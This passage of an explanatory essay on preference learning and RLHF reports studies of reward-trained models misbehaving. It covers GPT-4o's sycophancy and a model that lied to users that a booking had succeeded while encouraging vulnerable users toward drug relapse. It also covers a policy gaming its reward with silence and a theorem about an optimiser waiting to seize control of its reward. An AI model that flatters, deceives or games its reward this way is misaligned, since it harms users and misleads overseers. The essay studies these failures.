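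If the advantage comes from training on the learner's own answers, that supports the third view in the dispute about imitation. If it comes from judgements being simpler to learn than the behaviour they judge, then copying a judge and copying a writer are different learning problems, even where the objectives are formally the same.

### The same comparisons, different training pairs

Swamy's team trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise forum posts. After SFT on about 117,000 examples, they used about 93,000 human comparisons in two ways. Offline DPO fitted the policy directly to the comparisons. Online DPO first fitted a reward model to them. The reward model started from the same SFT model, with one extra layer that outputs a score. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained with DPO on the best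 and worst as a new pair. Both methods used the same loss and settings, so they differed only in which pairs of summaries the policy trained on.

GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries of 600 posts with summaries written by people. The win rates are averages over three training runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
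| Offline DPO, second pass | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

When online DPO started from the SFT model, it beat one pass of offline DPO by about six points at both sizes, using the same number of training steps. When it started from the offline DPO model, it beat two offline passes by seven points, using the same number of steps in total. With 600 posts, the sampling error of a single win rate is about two points, so these leads are probably not due to chance.

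### Five rival explanations

The learner's own answers contain no new human information, because the reward model that labels them learned from the old comparisons. Swamy and colleagues therefore reject, on theoretical grounds, the idea that these answers are valuable in themselves. Given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling any answers. Sampling them could still make training easier in practice.

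Offline DPO might also fail to keep the policy close to the reference policy. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers, and the stored pairs may not include the answers the policy has drifted towards. Swamy's team accepts that this contributes to the gap. But in earlier work, adding an explicit penalty to DPO did not fully close it, and some methods with no reference policy do well.

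A third possibility is that online training is an easier optimisation problem. Both methods minimise the same loss, so Swamy's team tested a subtler version of this idea, that redundant examples reduce the computation needed to find a good policy, just as filling in more squares of a sudoku makes it easier to solve even if the original squares already determine the solution. The team nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, but win rates rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. This counts against the explanation but doesn't exclude it, because the benefit may already have levelled off.

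Reward models might instead make better use of varied data, since the human comparisons covered summaries from many models. To test this, Swamy's team built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. On this data, offline DPO won 56.8% of the time, and adding a round of online DPO raised this to 65.2%, so the advantage did not depend on varied data.

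But the same experiment gives some support to the third view. Online DPO starting from the SFT model won 58.8% of the time, only two points more than offline DPO, compared with six points in the main experiment. Swamy and colleagues expected the smaller gap, because both methods now trained on the SFT model's summaries and differed mainly in who labelled them. Still, it suggests that much of the original gap came from using other models' summaries. The 65.2% is also harder to interpret than the main result, because this experiment had no second offline pass for comparison.

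Experiments by Swamy's team did not rule out the fifth explanation, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The team trained three scorers on the same comparisons: an ordinary reward model, a policy whose log-probabilities served as scores, and a DPO policy scored relative to its reference. At 1.4 billion parameters, their likelihoods on held-out comparisons were 0.593, 0.567 and 0.526, where higher is better. The ranking was the same when each scorer picked the best of many new summaries. However, the reward model was already better on familiar kinds of summary, which this explanation does not account for.

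### The verdict as a simpler function

Swamy and colleagues propose that a verdict is often a simpler function than the behaviour it judges. Computer scientists call this a generation–verification gap.

Suppose the task is to write three digits that add up to 20. A judge only has to add up the digits. But a writer who is to produce every correct answer equally often must know, before writing the first digit, how many ways there are to finish after each possible first digit. There are eight ways to finish after a 9, one after a 2 (9 and 9), and none after a 0 or a 1. The writer should therefore start with 9 in 22% of answers, with 2 in 3%, and never with 0 or 1. The rule about the sum determines these probabilities, but the writer has to count the possible endings to work them out.

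A DPO policy's score for an answer is computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so fitting the score means fitting those probabilities. Turning a reward into a policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, but turning a policy into a reward only requires taking logarithms. Swamy's team therefore argues that a reward and a policy can take different amounts of data to learn even when they are equivalent in theory.

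If the reward model and the policy are equally flexible, there are as many possible reward models as policies, so their number alone doesn't make either easier to learn. Swamy and colleagues therefore also rely on the widely observed tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. On this account, training produces a simple reward model, and the second stage of RLHF considers only policies that are best under some simple reward model, while offline DPO has to search all policies. They prove that RLHF finds the policy in this smaller set that best explains the comparisons, provided the policy network can represent everything in the set. The theorem doesn't show that human preferences are simple enough for the restriction to help.

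Experiments with reward models of different sizes give some evidence that judging summaries is simple. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did. Larger reward models didn't help the 1.4-billion-parameter policy either, although noisy comparisons may have limited those reward models.

### Tasks where the advantage nearly disappears

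If this account is right, online DPO should lose its advantage when judging is about as complicated as writing. Swamy's team tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

They first limited summaries to two words. A summary this short is close to a single action, for which converting scores into a policy takes only the exponentials used in the three-answer example. GPT-4o wrote the pairs for training, chose the winners and judged the results. Offline DPO won 21.9% of the time and online DPO won 23.2%, compared with 6.3% for the SFT model. With 6,000 test posts, the 1.3-point difference between offline and online DPO may be due to chance.

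In the other test, a program scored each full-length summary by how many words it shared, in the same order, with a reference summary withheld from the policy and reward model. To judge perfectly, a reward model would need the reference summary for every post, and a policy that had those summaries could copy them. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO scored 0.352. A second offline pass scored 0.358, so the first pass had left some room for improvement.

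These tests are the best evidence for the account because it predicted when the advantage would disappear. But each test changed more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing. The two-word experiment also replaced human comparisons with GPT-4o's. In the word-overlap experiment, the reward model had to guess at a hidden text, so any explanation in which online training needs an accurate reward model would also predict poor results.

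All of these experiments used one collection of forum posts, and GPT-4o judged every win rate. The trained policies were also small, which may exaggerate the advantage. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer code, using either DPO on stored data or an online reinforcement learning method. The online method's lead in picking the best program from a set fell from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 points at 14 billion. These models were learning to judge rather than to write, so the results are only loosely comparable with Swamy's, and the idea that judging is easier than doing does not easily explain the remaining lead.

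### A judge that cannot do the task

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one while hardly ever producing a correct answer. This challenges the idea that a policy makes a worse judge because it also has to learn to produce good answers.

The proof uses the fact that a DPO policy's score for an answer depends on how much the answer's probability has changed from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives correct answers one time in a billion. At β = 1, the trained policy can score all correct answers one point above incorrect ones by raising their total probability to about 2.7 in a billion. It then ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one but still almost never gives a correct answer. The exact RLHF solution for the same scores would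 have the same problem, because it multiplies the same probability by the same factor.

Razin and colleagues confirmed this on the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but are thought to be hard to find. A policy with one billion parameters, trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes, picked the valid one 99.3% of the time in new networks, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. But when asked to produce routes, the policy never produced a valid one.

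Razin's team instead argues that policies are weak judges because they rely on particular words. DPO changes the probabilities of the tokens in the chosen and rejected answers, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer may not benefit, and its score can even fall. The team trained reward models and policies to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The reward models were right every time and the policies about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

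In broader tests with models of one to eight billion parameters, policies were also worse than reward models at judging paraphrased or translated answers. But they did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. If policies were worse judges simply because they had to learn something more complicated, we would expect them to do worse there too.

Reliance on particular words is therefore a rival explanation for why the reward models generalise better. Swamy's team thinks the reason is probably that verdicts are simpler to learn. On that account, a policy and a reward model should be about equally easy to learn when answers are very short, and they nearly tied on two-word summaries. Reliance on particular words does not obviously explain that near-tie. In a simplified setting, Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can fail to rank even one-token answers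 if the tokens did not appear in training, whereas a reward model can succeed. The near-tie therefore favours Swamy's account slightly, although most of the summaries probably used words seen in training. An experiment that varied the length and wording of answers separately would be a better test.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that learning a simple judgement can take less data than learning the behaviour it judges, in at least one constructed case. Suppose answers have d measurable features, only k of which affect the reward, and the data contain n comparisons. DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model designed to use only a few features can achieve an error of roughly k × log(d)/n. With 1,000 features, five of which matter, and 10,000 comparisons, these expressions are 0.1 and 0.0035,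 ignoring constants.

Shi's team also shows that reward models don't always help. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy. DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the policy network can represent the best policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward. The second case could easily arise when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion.

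### Where judging is no easier than doing

How much easier it is to judge a behaviour than to produce it depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that people can recognise great prose without being able to write it, and that picking a name from a list uses a partly different kind of memory from recalling the name. But someone who doesn't know at all when a bridge opened can't give the year or tell whether someone else's answer is right.

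Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much language models gain from having their answers checked. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, and defined the gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 answers right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The checker then accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct and the gain is 22 points. If the checker instead accepted 90% of both the right and the wrong answers, the gain would be zero.

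Gains were consistently larger on mathematical and logical tasks. Models gained little from checking their own answers on any task, and better problem-solvers were more likely to approve their own mistakes. Checkers from a different model family were more useful. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little because they already check their work as they go, which makes judging part of doing the task. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, compared with only 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

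*Hard2Verify* (2025) found that judging had a more consistent advantage in difficult open-ended mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then checked each step, and human experts marked both the steps and the checks. On average, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have had equal shares, so the models must have caught some of their own errors. But on a few problems, checking was harder than solving.

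A judge may also need to be more capable than the model it judges. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a policy with 1.7 billion parameters learned mathematics from a judge with 32 billion. When the researchers instead trained a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, the policy did no better than with an untrained judge of the same size. Swamy's team found that larger reward models made no difference for summaries, so the size a judge needs to be probably depends on the subject.

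### Matching success without copying

Swamy's explanation concerns comparisons, but a simple rule for judging answers can also help a learner that sees only demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues study questions with many correct answers. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and must answer new questions as successfully as the demonstrator. It is given a list of candidate rules for what counts as correct, including the true one, but no information about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

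Copying can be impossible in this setting even when the task is trivial. Suppose there are 2,000 questions, each with two equally good wordings of the answer, and the demonstrator arbitrarily picks one wording for each question and always uses it. After 1,000 demonstrations, at least half of the questions have not appeared. The learner can only guess which wording the demonstrator would use for those, but it still answers every question correctly because both wordings are correct.

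Maximum likelihood, the principle behind behaviour cloning, can fail completely here. Suppose a machine asks for a positive whole number below 20. It accepts either the eight primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19) or the nine even numbers, and the learner doesn't know which. The machine actually accepts the even numbers, and the demonstrator always types 2, the only number on both lists.

One natural approach is to consider one policy for each rule, which picks at random from the numbers the rule accepts. The primes policy gives each demonstration a probability of 1/8, and the even-numbers policy gives it 1/9. After 20 demonstrations, the primes policy is about ten times as likely to have produced the data, and this ratio grows with further demonstrations. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the primes policy, which is correct one time in eight, although a policy that always typed 2 would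 be correct every time.

A more flexible clone would learn to type 2, but flexibility causes a different problem when the questions change. Suppose each question is new, "no" is always correct, and the learner can't rule out that "yes" is also always correct. A policy that answers "no" to the training questions and "yes" to all others fits the demonstrations perfectly but fails on almost every new question. Maximum likelihood gives no reason to reject it. A real network might well generalise correctly, but because of its own tendencies rather than the training objective.

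Joshi's team proposes a learner that keeps track of which rules could still be true:

1. Every candidate rule starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each question, the learner adds up the weights of the rules that accept each possible answer, and gives the answer with the highest total.
3. It then sees the demonstrator's answer and discards every rule that rejects it.
4. It doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

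If the demonstrations are always correct, this learner makes at most log₂(number of rules) mistakes, or ten for a list of 1,024 rules, even though nobody tells it whether its answers were correct. The learner gives the answer with the most weight behind it, so step 3 removes at least as much weight as step 4 adds, and the total weight never rises from its starting value of 1,024. The true rule is never discarded, and its weight doubles with each mistake. After 11 mistakes its weight would be 2,048, which is more than the total.

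Without the doubling, the learner could make more than 500 mistakes on some lists of 1,024 rules. The guarantee weakens only gradually if the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes. If the learner may give three answers to each question and only one needs to be correct, a version of the method makes at most five mistakes.

When demonstrators are always correct, assuming a short list of possible rules is weaker than the usual assumption of a short list of possible demonstrators. Any list of demonstrators gives an equally short list of rules, each accepting whatever one demonstrator might write. But a short list of rules can allow a vast number of demonstrators, because even a single rule may accept many answers.

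The method isn't yet practical for language models. A reward model with a billion 32-bit parameters could take up to 2 to the power of 32 billion forms, and the learner would have to keep a weight for each one. Even the bound on its mistakes would be 32 billion. Joshi and colleagues leave a workable version to future research, so their result only shows what demonstrations make possible in principle.

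It does show that the kind of data does not determine the kind of learning. In the number example, a flexible clone types 2 because the demonstrator did. Joshi's learner also types 2, but it does so because 2 satisfies both rules, and it would type 2 before seeing any demonstrations. It never determines whether the true rule is "prime" or "even", so it hasn't inferred the demonstrator's reward either. If a later demonstrator typed 4, the learner would discard the primes rule and could then type any even number, including ones nobody had demonstrated.

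## What user ratings record, and what happens when predicted ratings are maximised

Judging an answer may be simpler than writing one, but a rating is still something a person did at a particular moment. It can be affected by the wording of the question, the rater's idea of what should have happened, or the conversation being about to end. A model that imitates a rater well reproduces all of these effects. This does little harm while the model only predicts ratings, but a policy trained to maximise the predictions will do whatever raises them, whether or not its answers improve.

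### Judging the outcome or the decision

When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, they assumed that a rater adds up the reward in each clip and tends to pick the clip with the higher total, known as the partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes instead that raters judge how well the learner chose. On this model, a rater compares each action with the best one available. The shortfall is the action's regret:

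regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the most reward the learner could expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the most it could expect after taking action a there. A clip's regret is the sum over its steps, and the choice between clips again follows a logistic function:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1)]))

Suppose a delivery van loses a point for every step it takes. In one clip it drives two steps towards its destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a rater who adds up rewards would pick each half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the van lost two points going the wrong way and must lose two more to get back. A rater who judges by regret would prefer the first clip 98% of the time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences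 and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) discusses a similar pair of clips and predicts that most readers will side with the regret model. In the 2022 tests with human raters, the regret model also described people's choices better, and the rewards learned using it were better.

If people do rate this way, a reward model that assumes partial return misinterprets their ratings. For each step, it learns a grade for the decision, near zero for the best move and negative for a poor one, which the system then treats as a reward for the result. Skalse and colleagues' proof about comparisons of short clips would also not apply to such raters. The two models of how people rate differ only when a task has several steps. They make the same predictions for a chatbot that answers one question, because the answer is the whole task.

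### Changing the ratings without changing the preferences

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could change how people rate without changing what those people value. They taught every participant the same scoring rules for a simple delivery game and excluded those who failed a comprehension test. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers encouraged some groups to judge the routes by partial return or by regret, and gave control groups no such encouragement.

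For each model, the table gives the share of ratings that matched the choice an error-free rater following that model would make, first for the control group and then for the group encouraged to follow the model.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each route's partial return or regret | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
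| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught it in one game, collected ratings in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect even though nobody told participants to use them. In practice, developers can't show raters these numbers because they don't know the reward in advance, but they can train raters and choose the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved ratings about ten points towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no detectable effect, perhaps because people were already judging that way. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither this question nor a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", had a significant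 effect on its intended measure.

The groups in the last three experiments were small. Only nine or ten people gave the several hundred ratings behind these percentages, but the significance tests treat each rating as independent. The teaching experiment also changed the question. People who had learned to calculate partial return were asked which route had "the highest score so far", so we can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the wording. Their average agreement with the rule was only 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 among those taught regret.

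Getting people to follow the assumed model usually improved the reward learned from their ratings, but ratings from people taught partial return gave comparatively poor rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from partial returns alone. They suggest collecting both kinds of rating, since ratings based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while ratings based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

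These results make it hard to treat a rating as a direct measure of what a person wants. The participants had learned the same values, yet their ratings differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on what was on the screen. The formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* can account for this, but only if the modeller knows which question the rater was really answering.

### Raters who disagree

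Most reward models also pool the ratings of many people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A policy that maximises pooled approval always gives the more popular answer, so the same 49% of people are unhappy every time, whereas a policy that copies the proportions leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the split corresponds to a gap in scores of only 0.04. A population in which everybody was almost indifferent would produce the same gap, so the pooled ratings can't show whether people disagree strongly or barely have a preference.

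Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't solve this. Let W be how much the prediction error varies from one rating to the next by the same person, and B how much the average error varies between people. With m raters giving n ratings each, the main term in the bound that Barreto and colleagues prove is proportional to

√[(W/n + B) / m]

Suppose W is 0.2, B is 0.05 and the developer can afford 10,000 ratings. The expression is 0.071 if ten raters give 1,000 ratings each, and 0.008 if 1,000 raters give ten each. Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't reduce B/m, so in theory the best use of a budget is to get one rating from each of as many people as possible. Barreto's team proposes a reward model that learns a set of features shared by everyone, then uses a few ratings from a new user to learn how much weight that user gives each feature.

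Disagreement between raters also makes it hard to test a model that imitates them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that Meta trained to play AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Training a reward model on such judgements raised its accuracy at predicting one annotator chosen at random only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%, which suggests that disagreement had hidden most of the improvement in the first test.

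### Who presses the button, and when

Paid raters judge whatever the developer shows them, but chatbot users choose whether to react. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users of Meta's assistant would give a reply a heart. Users did this for about 0.1% of messages. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to say goodbye.

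For training, the researchers labelled a reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. The 0 covers users who disliked the reply, users who liked it but did not rate it, and users who did not know that holding a finger on a message brings up the heart. The label accurately records what users did, but it is weak evidence of what most of them thought.

Nie and colleagues also found that users tend not to give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and wait for the concrete answer that follows. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore learns to score long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between romantic role-play and image requests, so a model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the type of conversation.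 Its predictions may also reflect how satisfied the user seemed earlier, instead of the quality of the latest reply.

Even so, hearts are some evidence of satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the assistant's replies had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These correlations may arise because people who are fond of the assistant both react more and stay longer.

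### Why an error in a copied rater matters more

Suppose a model trained on written answers invents a citation in about one answer out of 1,000. Suppose also that a reward model overrates answers with invented citations by 5 points and scores all other answers correctly. The reward model's average error over the writing model's answers is then 0.005 points, which a test on held-out comparisons would probably miss.

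Rewards appear as exponents in the exact RLHF solution, so a reward model that overrates a rare kind of answer can make it common. If all answers deserve the same score but the model overrates those with invented citations by 5 points, their share rises from 0.1% to 13% at β = 1, and to 96% at β = 0.5. Underrating would do much less harm. If the model underrated one good answer in 1,000 by 5 points, that answer would almost disappear and the other 999 would take its place.

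Researchers call the resulting decline over-optimisation. In a 2023 study that Cohen and colleagues summarise, Gao, Schulman and Hilton built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the starting policy's answers. They then trained policies on the proxy. As optimisation increased, the real reward rose at first and then fell, roughly following an upside-down parabola.

Deployed systems now provide direct measurements. Han's model of hearts was an excellent predictor. Across ten versions of the assistant that nobody had trained to earn hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The researchers then trained the assistant on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each:

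| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, including to a user who had only typed gibberish. Both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The heart predictor was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it gave refusals lower scores even when refusing was right. It had still ranked ordinary versions of the assistant correctly, because optimisation had not pushed any of them towards its mistakes.

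In this case users did give more hearts, as predicted. Version 12 of Meta's character model failed in a different way. Its win rate, as scored by the reward model, was 70.7% on user traffic, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a week-long test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth hardly changed. Nie's team concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably. Afterwards they aimed to keep the win rate below 65%, and the next three versions did better. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, based on eight public versions, one of which failed.

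Reward models that imitate raters also go out of date. A reward model trained on Meta's annotations up to September 2024 chose correctly on 72.5% of that month's pairs but 57.2% of October's. Adding October's data raised its accuracy on October's pairs to 72.1%. In a separate comparison, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% deeper engagement than training on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. Both results support the view that the training data need to cover situations the current learner produces.

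Some faults become more common even without any error in the reward model. When Nie's team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy imitating the style of earlier turns, although the reward model may also have favoured the exuberant wording that tends to accompany emojis. Imitation can therefore raise a fault above its rate in the data, because a model that copies its own previous reply can amplify the fault within a single conversation.

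### The GPT-4o episode

The best-known case of training on user ratings going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

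The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably added to the sycophancy. Changes to the model's memory of past conversations may also have contributed. OpenAI made several changes at once and published no test that separates their effects, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward.

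The tests before release missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide the launch measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, judged by measures such as thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. Counting thumbs-ups can't show that a model trained on them has become too eager to please. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users liked it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

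A more accurate copy of the raters would have helped with Meta's version 12, whose scores poorly predicted what users did. It would not have helped OpenAI much, because users in the trial did approve. The three-answer example is similar, because its reward model makes no errors and its raters prefer the flattering answer. If ratings are evidence about what people want, OpenAI misread that evidence, but if seeking approval differs in kind from copying people, the training did exactly what its objective specified.

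### Influencing the person who rates

A policy can also raise its ratings by changing what the rater believes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users. They repeatedly trained a safety-trained model with eight billion parameters on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings these users gave. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

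In another setting, users described temptations such as taking drugs again. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority gave high ratings to encouragement to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change, which is unsurprising when so few users receive the harmful responses. This is the kind of personalisation Barreto's team wants, applied to people whose approval is a bad guide to their interests. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the individual rater.

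The attempted remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather.

The main weakness of the study is that Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for how the simulated users would react, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. The study shows that models trained this way learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real users resemble them. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study by Wen and colleagues in which human raters were misled about factual and programming questions.

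### What a written correction adds

Users also tell chatbots in words what is wrong with an answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether these corrections are useful. They planted errors in 2,000 answers, for example by reversing a cause and its effect, and asked two models to improve each answer with and without feedback describing the error. They repeated the test on 1,000 answers from real conversations, using the feedback that users had written.

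| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Larger model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

A strong language model then judged the two revisions without seeing the feedback. In the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer who relied on this judge might conclude that user feedback was worthless. Training can go wrong in the same way when a copied rater replaces the user, because the rater can't reward a correction it doesn't recognise as correct.

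The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors, because the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested the revision of single answers, not training, which would require a developer to decide whom a correction applies to. Another model classified only 47.9% of the users' complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Many of the rest were personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan.

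### Whether a copied writer can restrain the policy

RLHF limits over-optimisation with a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference policy trained largely to imitate human writing. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that this protection can fail against a capable optimiser even if the people being imitated would never do anything harmful.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the order in which two distributions are compared. Suppose a pharmacist never hands over a certain drug without a prescription, and a model trained on the pharmacist's records gives this a probability of one in 1,000 because the records can't rule it out. The divergence of the pharmacist from the model, which imitation training reduces, is only 0.001. A policy identical to the model has no KL penalty, yet its divergence from the pharmacist is infinite.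 A policy that hands over the drug every time has a penalty of only log 1,000, or about 6.9. The penalty would rule this out only if the model gave it a probability of exactly zero, which training data can rarely justify.

This flaw would appear in one in 1,000 samples from the copy. When the copy is the reference policy for reward maximisation, an optimiser can search for the flaw and use it more often, incurring a penalty for departing from the copy. Optimisation can therefore find errors in a copied writer as well as in a copied rater.

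The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the person's behaviour. It gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person well. There is a longer one that predicts exactly the same behaviour until some event that has never happened, and from then on predicts whatever earns the most reward.
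2. The records fit both programs equally well, because they contain no example of the event.
3. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the longer program keeps about a billionth (2⁻³⁰) of the weight of the shorter one.
4. A policy can therefore wait for the event and then pursue maximum reward, at a total cost of about 30 bits of divergence, or 21 in the natural units used above.

The policy incurs this divergence once, however long it continues. Spread over 10,000 actions, it comes to 0.002 per action, so a developer who watches only the average divergence per word would notice almost nothing. The total divergence is small if the event and the reward are both simple to describe, and "add up the rewards" is a very simple description.

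More demonstrations hardly help, because they rule out only events that have already happened, and another simple event is always still to come, such as the first day of a new decade. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

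In the experiment, the language model Mixtral played a student, and a policy built on the same model played the teacher. After each reply from the student, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 according to how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The researchers found a constant KL penalty hard to tune, so they instead limited the teacher's total KL divergence over the whole conversation to either 10 or 20.

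The teacher learned to say nothing. Each blank reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and blank turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The teacher used most of its divergence budget to establish the silence in the first few turns, after which the reference model also predicted that the silence would continue. With a budget of 20, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep ignoring a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations in 85% of comparisons with the model trained on a budget of 10, and in 89% with the model trained on a budget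 of 20.

This result supports the claim that an optimiser can steer an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour within a small budget. It doesn't test the prediction that a very capable system would wait for a new event and then seize control of its reward, and the researchers say current systems are too weak to do this. Mixtral is also not the theorem's ideal imitator. The experiment was small, with three runs at a budget of 20 and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had learned too little.

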